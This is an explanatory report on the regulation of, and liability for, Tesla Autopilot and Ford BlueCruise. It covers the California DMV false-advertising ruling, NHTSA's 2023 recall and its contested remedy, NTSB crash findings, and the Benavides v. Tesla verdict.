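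The DMV began investigating in 2021. By August 2022 it had accused Tesla of false advertising, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV accuses Tesla of falsely advertising Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features* (2022). California also passed a law that year which "effectively bans" Tesla from marketing its cars as fully self-driving, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. The department itself dates its accusations to November 2023, presumably because it filed them again in a revised form. Tesla then replaced the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

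In June 2024, an administrative judge denied Tesla's request to dismiss the case, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). The hearing took five days in July 2025. The department objected to the two names and to a sentence on Tesla's website about trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

In a ruling quoted by Electrek, the judge found the name "Full Self-Driving" to be "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The judge considered "Autopilot" ambiguous rather than plainly false, but concluded that a reasonable person could take it to mean that the car doesn't need the driver's constant attention, and that Tesla had used the ambiguity to mislead people while keeping some deniability.

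The department adopted these findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. The department permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended. Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing and avoided any suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

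Tesla withdrew Autopilot itself as well as the name, so anyone in the United States or Canada who wants a new Tesla to steer itself has to subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), according to electrive's *Autopilot debate* (2026). California got rid of the name the judge had found ambiguous, but Tesla still uses most of the name the judge had found false, with "(Supervised)" added.

Meanwhile, in a complaint dated 13 February, Tesla had asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to cancel the order, which it called "deeply flawed" (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Tesla argued that the department had never proved that customers were confused, and that the department had known about the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. The delay is embarrassing for the department, but it doesn't affect whether the names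 were accurate.

A federal judge had allowed thousands of California buyers to sue Tesla as a class over its statement that its cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. On 16 October 2026, an appeals court threw out that order because the buyers could not show that they had all seen the statement, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did not decide whether the statement was false. The buyers have since asked a larger panel of the same court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

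### One system, three names

Tesla changed the name in Germany despite reportedly winning in court. A competition watchdog had tried to ban the word "Autopilot", but Tesla won on appeal, according to *Tesla Reportedly Wins Autopilot & FSD Marketing Lawsuit In Germany* (Loveday, 2022). Teslarati reported that the company only had to adjust its website, for example by promising features "in the near future" instead of "by the end of the year".

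Four years later, Tesla needed European governments to approve FSD, and several of them disliked the name. Italian officials wrote in internal correspondence that the name could make people think the car could drive unsupervised, as a Level 3 system does. Swedish consumer authorities asked for a review of the marketing. In October 2026, Tesla renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites, according to The Indian Express' *Tesla renames ‘Full Self-Driving’ to ‘Assisted Driving’ in Europe*. Germany's transport ministry said Tesla had offered the change itself, according to dpa-AFX's *Tesla benennt nach Kritik Assistenzsystem in Europa um*.

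Tesla had already dropped the FSD name in China in favour of "Intelligent Assisted Driving", according to Chip.pl's *Najambitniejszy projekt Tesli poleciał do kosza. Klienci wściekli, konkurencja triumfuje* (2025). Its American website still uses "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". A survey of new owners in all three markets might help show how much a name matters, although the software and local rules also differ.

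## What did the 2023 Tesla recall find, and did the remedy work?

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, which led to the December 2023 recall, was mainly about how the car checks that drivers are paying attention. The agency found that drivers who had met Tesla's own standard for attention still crashed into hazards they had time to see. Tesla then sent new software to nearly all of the recalled cars, but three years later there is still no public evidence that it prevents crashes.

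### Crashes into emergency vehicles

The case began on 13 August 2021, when NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of 11 crashes in which Teslas had run into emergency crews on or beside the road, according to the agency's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021). The crashes had injured 17 people and killed one. The evaluation covered about 765,000 cars.

On 8 June 2022, NHTSA moved the case up to an engineering analysis, the stage that often comes before a recall. By then it had counted 16 crashes into emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. It had dropped one of the original 11, in Laguna Beach, because the Tesla hit a vehicle parked out of traffic with no lights on.

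In most of the 16 crashes, a collision warning went off just before impact, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact. A car at 70 mph covers about 31 metres in a second, so a driver who started paying attention only then could do almost nothing.

Where video was available, the drivers should have been able to see the emergency vehicle for an average of eight seconds, Fortune (2022) reported from the agency's documents. A car at 70 mph travels about 250 metres in that time, so the drivers should have needed no warning. Many of them had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required.

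A stopped emergency vehicle with its lights on is among the most conspicuous obstacles a driver can meet, so drivers who miss one will probably miss other things too. NHTSA was already looking at similar crashes that involved no emergency vehicles, and it soon widened the investigation to Autopilot drivers in general.

### How 956 crashes became 467

By the end of August 2023, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on at the time or shortly before. It examined 446 in detail, using data logs, event data recorders and video from the cars' cameras. For the other 510, from the last year of the review, NHTSA relied mostly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

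| What NHTSA concluded | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver cancelled Autosteer, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| **Relevant to the investigation** | **467** | **13** |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little data to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot was not fully on | 81 | 7 |
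| The car was using the beta version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| **Total** | **956** | **29** |

The investigators set aside slightly more than half of the crashes, including 16 of the 29 fatal ones. The remaining 467 is a more credible count than the headline total, because a Tesla being hit from the side by another driver is not evidence of a fault in Autopilot. But they excluded 131 crashes only for lack of data. Some of those may well have belonged in the first three rows, so 467 could be too low.

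In the crashes on slippery roads, the car lost traction, usually on a wet road or similar surface, left its lane almost at once and often hit a barrier. Even a watchful driver has little time to regain control after losing traction. It would have been better to slow down or switch Autopilot off in the rain before that happened. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) notes that these drivers were using Autopilot in conditions outside Tesla's recommendations.

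The 111 accidental cancellations are a clear case of mode confusion. A driver who turned the wheel hard enough switched off the automatic steering, but the cruise control stayed on. Because the car held its speed, Autopilot still seemed to be driving, and the car then drifted out of its lane. Of the 55 such crashes NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

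### What an attentive driver would have seen

All 13 fatal crashes that NHTSA kept in its analysis were frontal, and they killed 14 people. In July 2023, a Model Y on a rural highway near Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. In March 2023, another Model Y hit a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina. The child was airlifted to hospital with serious injuries. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it, and could have avoided the child or hit them less hard.

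To test whether this was typical, the investigators reviewed the 143 frontal crashes in the detailed group. For 109 of them, they had enough data to measure how long the hazard was visible before impact.

| How long the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

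In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds' notice. As a rough estimate, a car at 70 mph travels about 156 metres in that time, and a driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard on a dry road can stop in about 120 metres. With only three seconds' notice, the driver would still hit the obstacle, but at about 40 mph and with a third of the energy the car would have at 70.

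These times slightly overstate how long drivers had to react, which favours NHTSA's case. A driver can see a truck 200 metres ahead before being able to tell that it has stopped, and working that out would take some of the five seconds. This matters for the crashes near the five-second line, but much less for the 19 in which the hazard was visible for ten seconds or more.

From the data logs, investigators could also establish how the driver responded before impact in 135 incidents. In 82% of these, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In 78%, the driver steered less than a second before impact or not at all. These groups must overlap, so in at least 60% of the incidents the driver neither braked nor steered until the last second, if at all.

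These percentages cover only crashes. Drivers who braked in time aren't in the data, so the 82% doesn't measure how often Autopilot users in general fail to react. The agency also didn't compare these drivers with similar drivers who were steering for themselves, some of whom also run into stopped vehicles without braking. The figures therefore show what went wrong in these crashes, but not whether Autopilot made such crashes more common. The gaps in Tesla's crash data would have made that hard to establish anyway.

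### The drivers had passed the check

The most important finding for anyone designing an attention reminder is that the cars had classed the drivers who crashed as engaged. NHTSA reported that these drivers had crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria".

These drivers had done what the car required. If they had been ignoring reminders, Tesla could have made the reminders louder or the penalties heavier. But a heavier penalty for failing a check doesn't deter a driver who passes it while looking at his phone, and a larger font doesn't help a driver who gets no reminder.

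This also fits the month-long study of Tesla drivers, who nearly always responded to reminders within seconds and spent more and more time on other things. With only fourteen volunteers, the study couldn't show that this habit led to crashes, and NHTSA's files covered the crashes but not the months of driving before them. Together, the study and the files are fairly good evidence that a driver can satisfy a torque sensor without supervising the car.

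### Weak checks and strong steering

A weak check on the driver's attention is not necessarily a defect, since many carmakers used torque sensors and a driver can hardly forget about a lane-centring system that wanders and needs correcting every minute. NHTSA objected to the combination in Autopilot, which was easy to turn on, steered with high control authority, and gave drivers more confidence than the systems the agency compared it with, while doing less to make sure they were watching. NHTSA called this a "mismatch of weak usage controls and high control authority" and concluded that it had created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

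To compare Autopilot with other Level 2 systems, NHTSA sent formal questions to Tesla and other carmakers, and its staff tested the cars. In the other systems they tried, a driver could steer a little, perhaps to give a cyclist more room, and lane centring would pause and then resume by itself. Autopilot resisted manual steering, and Autosteer switched off if the driver overcame the resistance. The agency thought this could discourage people from taking part in the driving at all.

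Drivers also had to apply enough force to the wheel to pass the attention check without applying so much that they cancelled Autosteer. NHTSA did not say how many of the 111 accidental cancellations began with a driver trying to answer a reminder, and it may have been none. A gaze-based check would avoid the risk of cancelling Autosteer this way, because looking at the road doesn't switch it off.

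Given this diagnosis, Tesla could check drivers more strictly or give Autopilot less control, for example by letting drivers steer along with it or by restricting it to the highways it was designed for. The recall tightened the driver checks somewhat but did very little to reduce Autopilot's control.

### A recall without agreement

Tesla decided on a voluntary recall on 5 December 2023, the day after its last meeting with NHTSA, though it still did not agree with the agency's analysis. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it nevertheless wrote that its own analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion" in the recall report.

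Both statements are narrowly accurate because the report describes the defect carefully. Tesla accepted that "in certain circumstances" the prominence and scope of Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It did not give a cause for the defect, although the form has a space for one. It also stressed that the driver is the operator of the car and responsible for its movement at all times.

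Tesla and NHTSA disagree mainly about whether a driver's inattention points to a defect in Autopilot. Tesla considers it misuse of a product that works as designed. NHTSA agreed that it was misuse but called it foreseeable, and treated the failure to guard against it as a defect. Tesla's position has some merit. Over two million cars had Autopilot, NHTSA found 467 relevant crashes in more than five years, and it had no reliable crash rate to show that the cars would have been safer without it. But NHTSA had found the same pattern in every Tesla model and hardware version, which is hard to attribute to a few reckless owners.

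Tesla found nine warranty claims that might be related to the problem, the earliest from July 2021. The number is probably low because warranty claims are a poor way to detect this kind of defect, since a driver who hits a parked truck while looking at his phone has no faulty part to report.

### Five changes to the software

Tesla's filing described the remedy in general terms. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter sent to Tesla five months later, breaks the remedy into five items.

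| Problem | What Tesla changed | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers don't notice that Autosteer has cancelled | Drivers can choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk, and an accidental override then cancels the cruise control too | Off by default in cars already on the road, and reversible |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks when the car approaches traffic controls, such as a stop sign | Autopilot still works there |
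| Drivers stop attending as soon as they turn it on | Closer monitoring just after activation | Tesla later altered the sensitivity |
| Drivers stop attending later in the trip | One-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements | Affects only drivers who fail the checks |
| Alerts are small and easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the centre screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

The first item addresses the accidental cancellations well. With the older two-pull setting, overriding Autosteer left the cruise control on. With the new one, an override turns the whole system off and the car slows down, which the driver can feel without looking at a screen. But owners of recalled cars had to find the option in a menu and turn it on. They could also turn it off again, and the agency's testers did so while driving. The drivers who need this setting are those who don't know that an override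 leaves the cruise control running, so they have little reason to look for it.

The heaviest of the five penalties is a one-week suspension from Autopilot. It applies after the car has forced Autopilot off three or five times, depending on whether a cabin camera is available. Tesla calls each forced shutoff a strikeout. According to NHTSA's letter, a strikeout follows three strikes, which drivers get for letting an alert escalate or for needing frequent warnings. If that is literally accurate, a driver would have to collect 9 or 15 strikes before being suspended.

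Few drivers are likely to be suspended. In the month-long study, which used the older software, one of the 14 drivers had 12 lockouts, and nobody else can have had more than two. If a lockout counts as a forced disengagement, the new rule would have suspended only that driver. The rule might still be worth having, since that driver may be much more dangerous than the rest. But the other drivers also became less attentive as the month went on, and the suspension wouldn't have affected them.

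None of the five items dealt directly with slippery roads, which accounted for 145 of the 467 crashes. Tesla released one update to reduce hydroplaning crashes and another for high-speed collisions in lanes that become turn-only, but it included neither in the recall, and NHTSA asked why. A recall gives the company duties that an ordinary update does not, such as writing to owners and reporting how many cars it has fixed.

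### Twenty more crashes

On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a recall query, a follow-up investigation into whether the remedy was good enough. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites the agency's own early tests and 20 crashes of cars that already had the new software.

Nine of the 20 cars had hit something in their path, six had lost grip, and in five the driver had apparently cancelled the steering assistance by accident. These proportions are almost the same as before the recall. The opening document lists no deaths or injuries for the 20 cars.

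| Type of crash | Before the recall (467) | With the remedy installed (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 45% | 45% |
| Loss of grip | 31% | 30% |
| Accidental cancellation | 24% | 25% |

The 20 crashes show that all three types could still happen with the new software. The table doesn't show whether the remedy reduced crashes, because the percentages would be the same if it had cut every type in half. The close match is also partly luck, since with only 20 crashes, one or two more of any type would have changed the percentages noticeably.

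There were 216 relevant crashes in the last 12 months of NHTSA's original review, or 18 a month. The 20 later crashes came in the four and a half months after the recall began, or fewer than five a month. A defender of Tesla could cite this apparent fall of about three-quarters to claim that the recall was a great success.

This comparison is no better. Many cars didn't have the update for the first part of those months, so fewer cars could have crashed with it installed. NHTSA also called its count preliminary, and crash reports can arrive late. In August 2025 the agency opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Tesla was required to report most of these crashes within one or five days of learning about them, according to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*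 (2025). The agency sent Tesla a formal follow-up letter in October, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). If reports were also delayed in the spring of 2024, a count made that April would have been too low.

Without a figure for how far people drove on Autopilot with the remedy installed, the 20 crashes NHTSA counted don't show whether the crash rate rose or fell. Suppose the old software had one relevant crash for every 20 million miles on Autopilot. Twenty crashes over 200 million miles with the remedy would be one every 10 million miles, twice the old rate, while 20 over 800 million miles would be one every 40 million, half the old rate.

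Even with the mileage, 20 crashes is a small sample. Chance could easily produce that count if the long-run average for the same mileage were as low as 13 or as high as 30. A remedy that prevented a fifth of crashes would be well worth having, but nobody could detect its effect in a sample this small.

### A test with the camera covered

NHTSA also tested the update directly, which is faster than waiting for crash counts. At its vehicle research centre, testers covered the cabin camera and compared cars before and after the update. They found no difference in when the warning sequence began.

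Covering the camera makes for a demanding but fair test, because some of the recalled cars have no cabin camera and some owners block theirs. In those cars Autopilot has to rely on the steering wheel check, which the drivers in the crashes had been passing. If the warnings start no sooner than before, a driver in such a car can look away for just as long before the first one. Because the test looked only at when the warnings began, it doesn't show that the remedy was useless. The larger text or the suspensions may help, and a car with a working camera may now react earlier.

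Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies the safety of automated driving, told Fortune (2024) it was clear to everyone watching "that Tesla tried to do the least possible remedy". He saw the recall as an attempt to pacify the regulator. The optional setting and the unchanged warnings support his view, but he was responding to the agency's letter of questions before Tesla had answered any of them.

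The same NHTSA letter raised a problem that mechanical recalls rarely have, which is that a software remedy can change with any later update. After the recall, Tesla changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring that follows activation and the period over which the software samples the driver's behaviour. The letter doesn't indicate whether this made the check stricter or looser. A test of one version of the remedy may therefore not apply to the next.

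### Installed in 98.8% of the cars

The recall was very successful as measured by the share of cars remedied. Tesla had remedied 1,821,966 cars, or 90%, by its first quarterly report in May 2024. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), the total had reached 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars (98.8%) by January 2026. Few recalls that require a visit to a dealer could match that rate.

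The remaining 23,728 cars may not all be on the road. The recall goes back to cars built in 2012, so some must have been scrapped, stolen or exported, but Tesla reported none.

But a completion rate measures only what share of the cars have the new software. A car counts as remedied even if its owner has never found the optional setting, and the rate would be just as high if the new warnings had no effect on anyone. This hardly matters in an ordinary recall, because engineers can test a new part on a bench and be fairly sure it will work in every car. This remedy is supposed to work by changing what two million drivers do, and the only way to find out whether it does is to watch them or count their crashes.

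In its letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the data needed for such a count, including the miles driven on Autopilot each week, separately for cars with and without the remedy, and the number of hands-on-wheel warnings, strikes and suspensions. For every crash, it asked for the time between the last warning and the impact. It also asked whether Tesla had tested each change on human participants, whether it had predicted how many crashes each would prevent, and how many cars had the single-pull setting on.

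The weekly mileage could be especially useful because Tesla sent out the update in stages. For some months, cars with and without the new software were driving in the same weather and traffic. Comparing their crash rates week by week would avoid some of the problems of a simple before-and-after comparison, but not all, because the cars updated first may have had newer hardware or different kinds of owners.

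### No published answer

Tesla submitted its first answers to NHTSA on the deadline, 1 July 2024. It requested confidential treatment for the entire response, so there is no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024).

The answers about the five remedies took longer. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) records that on 21 August the agency extended the deadline to 28 August for these answers and for Tesla's account of its use of human-factors research. It did so because of a new online portal for submitting documents. Six days later, NHTSA gave Tesla until 4 September to send the attachments about the updates it had left out of the recall, because the portal was causing technical difficulties.

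That memo of 27 August 2024 appears to be the latest public document in the case. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not seem to have published a closing report, a finding on the remedy or a request for a second recall. The query may well still be open, but the agency has not recently confirmed this.

The agency has closed other Tesla investigations in the meantime. In April 2026 it ended one into a feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone, after Tesla updated the software, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature after software*. The crashes involved happened at low speed and injured nobody, and NHTSA said that closing the case did not mean there was no defect. It also closed an investigation into the loss of power steering in about 376,000 cars, given a recall in early 2025, as The Straits Times' *US safety agency ends power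 steering probe into 376,000 Tesla EVs* reported. Both cases concerned what the car did, whereas to close the Autopilot query on the evidence, NHTSA has to decide whether drivers now pay more attention. It has probably had much of Tesla's data on that since the summer of 2024.

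## Who was held responsible when supervised cars crashed?

NHTSA judged Autopilot on hundreds of crashes at once, but crash investigators and juries take one crash at a time and decide how much of it to attribute to the driver and how much to the carmaker. Juries do this to decide who pays damages, while the NTSB looks for causes so that it can recommend ways to prevent the next crash. Federal law bars lawyers from using NTSB reports as evidence in suits for damages.

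The NTSB has treated inattentive driving as partly a design problem since the 2016 crash in Williston, after which it criticised Tesla's use of steering torque to judge attention. After the 2018 crash in Mountain View, where the driver had been playing a game on his phone, it asked NHTSA to evaluate Tesla's system and ensure any defects were corrected. In its 2026 report on Ford, the NTSB grouped Mountain View with crashes in Delray Beach, Florida, and Culver City, California, as cases in which drivers had relied too much on the automation and stopped monitoring it. The Teslas in these cases monitored attention through the steering wheel, while the two Fords that crashed in 2024 had a camera pointed at the driver's eyes.

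### San Antonio: twelve seconds of clear road

The 44-year-old Ford driver in San Antonio was on his way home to Houston, following directions to a charging station. He had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. Police found no signs that he had been drinking.

The road was straight, dry and lit. The driver had a clear view of the stopped Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at 74.7 mph. Investigators concluded that at least some of the Honda's lights were probably on. Ahead of him, a woman driving a Chevrolet without cruise control changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda.

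The Ford's driver had looked away before the Honda came into clear view, and he was still looking away when BlueCruise gave its second alert, 8 seconds before impact. The Honda was then about 880 feet ahead, and by a rough estimate an attentive driver could have stopped in half that distance. But the Ford's driver only glanced at the road in the last 5 seconds, and neither he nor the car braked or steered.

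So the second reminder came early enough to prevent the crash, but it didn't, probably because people often miss things they don't expect when they only glance at the road. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Kosovicheva and colleagues (2022), in which people watched very brief clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, they missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens (2007), drivers took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard after looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds, and they crashed more often. After looking inside for less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds to respond and had no collisions.

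The driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Two weeks later, according to Ford's notes of a conversation with him, he said he had definitely been paying attention to the road. The gaze data contradict this, but he may well have believed it. Someone who looks up every second or two can feel that he is watching the road, and the car's software had also classified him as attentive.

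The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times that at which Texas presumes a driver is drunk. Nobody could establish why he had stopped in the centre lane.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Ford driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which it traced to overreliance on the automation. The contributing factors were the inability of the Ford's systems to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position, which its driver's drinking may explain. In its finding, the NTSB criticised the car's capabilities but didn't name Ford as a company.

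### Philadelphia: drunk, distracted and 27 mph over the limit

Just after 3 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Toyota Prius was disabled in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, inside a work zone. The driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise in hands-free mode hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph zone. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing in the road, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car.

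The Ford's driver, who was 23, told police that she had been drinking and that she was driving no faster than 64 mph. The NTSB worked backwards from a hospital test to estimate her blood alcohol at the time of the crash at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08. She had also used cannabis, though the test couldn't show how recently, and this may have made her impairment worse.

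BlueCruise alerted her once, 26 seconds before the crash. For the last 5 seconds, the system recorded her eyes as continuously on the windscreen and rated her as attentive with high confidence. The investigators think she was probably looking at a phone held above the steering wheel. They were never able to examine the phone, so they base this on one photograph from the cabin camera, her failure to react, and a later test in which the same kind of camera system classified a man looking at a phone as looking at the road.

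A sober driver at 71 mph would also have had a hard time avoiding the Elantra. Because the road curved, the driver could have seen it for only about 5 seconds, or less if the Hyundai Genesis in front blocked the view. The Genesis driver swerved around the Elantra but lost control and hit the barriers. At 45 mph, the Elantra would have been in view for nearly 8 seconds, and the NTSB also concluded that the Ford's collision warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to help.

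The finding involves Ford because of the car's speed. The Mach-E has an optional cruise control feature that reads the speed limit and lets the driver set a speed up to 20 mph above it, but BlueCruise works without this feature. Ford's map still showed the old limit of 55 mph for this stretch. If the car had relied on the map, the driver could have set 75 mph, faster than she was going. If its camera had read the 45 mph signs, which take precedence over the map, she could have set 65 mph. The car didn't record whether she had the feature on.

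As in San Antonio, the NTSB listed the driver first in its finding, for impairment and distraction stemming from "overreliance on and misuse of" the automation. It found that her speed contributed to the crash, and it named Ford as also contributing through its "inadequate integration" of speed management with BlueCruise.

### No equipment failed

Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is a fair description of how the cars drove, since they did what Ford had designed them to do. The NTSB objected to the design, but some of the design choices it criticised had nothing to do with these two crashes.

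| Ford's design choice | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| A 0.2-second look at the road resets the distraction timer | Probably spared the driver another alert | No sign that it mattered |
| A phone in the line of sight counts as the road | No phone visible in the cabin photograph | Probably spared the driver another alert |
| Above 65 mph, cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles | Applied, at 74.7 mph | Applied, at 72.4 mph |
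| Drivers can switch off emergency braking and keep BlueCruise | Braking was on | Braking was on |
| BlueCruise doesn't require the speed-limit feature | About 5 mph over the limit | About 27 mph over the limit |

Neither driver had switched off emergency braking, though letting drivers do so is hard to defend in a car that steers itself. In Philadelphia the braking system was on but didn't recognise the danger. Its combined radar and camera data first registered a stationary vehicle ahead 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0. Emergency braking requires a confidence of 5.

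Ford can best defend the 65 mph cut-off, which it chose because it feared that cars would brake for signs and bridges. Changing it would require better sensors or accepting more false braking. The timer is much harder to defend, because the camera was already recording how often the San Antonio driver looked away, and Ford only had to add the glances together.

In the San Antonio crash, the module that should have saved BlueCruise data and pictures of the road recorded nothing, though this failure played no part in causing the crash. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power, but police video showed the car's hazard lights still flashing afterwards.

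The maker holds much of the evidence needed to assign responsibility. Ford had to retrieve and decrypt the data from both cars, using a tool that isn't sold commercially. According to the NTSB, neither its investigators nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on without Ford's help. Ford heard about the Philadelphia crash a month late, from the NTSB, which had heard about it from a state police officer looking for someone who knew the system. Without a federal investigation, a victim's family might never find out that the other car was steering itself.

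### Key Largo: a jury divides the blame

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Carrier Management (2026), and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was badly hurt.

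McGee settled with the victims' side in a separate suit, as Fortune (2025) reported, which left Tesla to face the jury alone. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a summary of the case, lists three alleged design defects:

- Autopilot shut off if a driver kept his hands off the wheel too long, but he could turn it straight back on by shifting into park and then into drive.
- Tesla had designed it for divided highways with limited access, but a driver could use it on any road with lane markings.
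- It neither warned McGee nor braked when it detected obstacles, including a pedestrian.

Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to end the case before trial, arguing that McGee was to blame. It had good evidence for this, because McGee had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator, taking the car from the 45 mph he had set to 62 mph, according to CleanTechnica's *Florida judge denies Tesla motion for summary judgement in wrongful death suit* (2025).

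In June 2025 Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation but let the design and warning claims proceed. McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely, but Bloom held that he was not necessarily the only one to blame, especially since he had testified that he was relying on Autopilot to prevent a crash (Stempel, 2025). The warning claim survived partly because an owner might have trouble finding Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

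This was also the first such case in which the victim was a third party, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Tesla can argue that a driver read the warnings and accepted the terms, but Benavides Leon had not agreed to anything.

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Axios' *Tesla ordered to pay millions over deadly Autopilot crash* (2025) described the verdict as the first to hold Tesla partly liable for misuse of Autopilot. According to the Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*, Tesla was found liable because its technology allowed McGee to take his eyes off the road and then failed to warn him that the road was ending. The percentages don't show which of the alleged defects mattered most to the jurors.

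The jury valued the harm at $129 million and assigned two-thirds of the blame to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share is about $42.6 million, which Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* breaks down as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Tesla also owes $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. These make up more than four-fifths of what it has to pay and do not depend on how the jury divided the blame.

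The size of the award is also in dispute. Before the trial, the two sides agreed to limit punitive damages to a multiple of compensatory damages. Tesla says the limit is three times its own share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total award to $172 million (Michigan Public, 2025). The plaintiffs say the multiple applies to all the compensatory damages. Three times $129 million is $387 million, so on their reading the $200 million in punitive damages stands.

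### After the verdict

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). After the verdict, it asked Judge Bloom to set the result aside or order a new trial, arguing that the verdict contradicted "basic Florida tort law, the Due Process Clause, and common sense" and that references to Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

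The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In September, the victims' side told the court that the jury had heard enough to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness and denied that a defect caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

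Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has sided with Tesla in asking the court to set aside the verdict or at least apply what they describe as a state limit of three to one on punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), relaying Electrek. A Florida senator's bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March.

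One verdict is weak evidence of how juries in general would divide the blame. Fortune noted before the trial that suits against Tesla over crashes often end in dismissal or settlement. Companies have good reason to settle the cases they expect to lose, and no jury assigns percentages of fault in those cases. Tesla presumably took this one to trial because it expected to win, so the verdict may be stronger evidence than a typical case of how jurors respond to a defense that blames the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) makes a similar point about that defense but warns that the award might not survive the appeal.

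WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, warns in its article *Benavides v. Tesla* that companies risk punitive damages when a court or jury thinks their marketing overpromised. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer in the case had told the jury that the name "Autopilot" itself showed Tesla was willing to mislead people.

### Criminal law looks only at the driver

A criminal court decides whether the driver committed an offence and doesn't divide fault by percentage. The person behind the wheel of a Level 2 car is still driving it, so the ordinary offences apply, including drunk driving, even if the carmaker's safeguards were weak.

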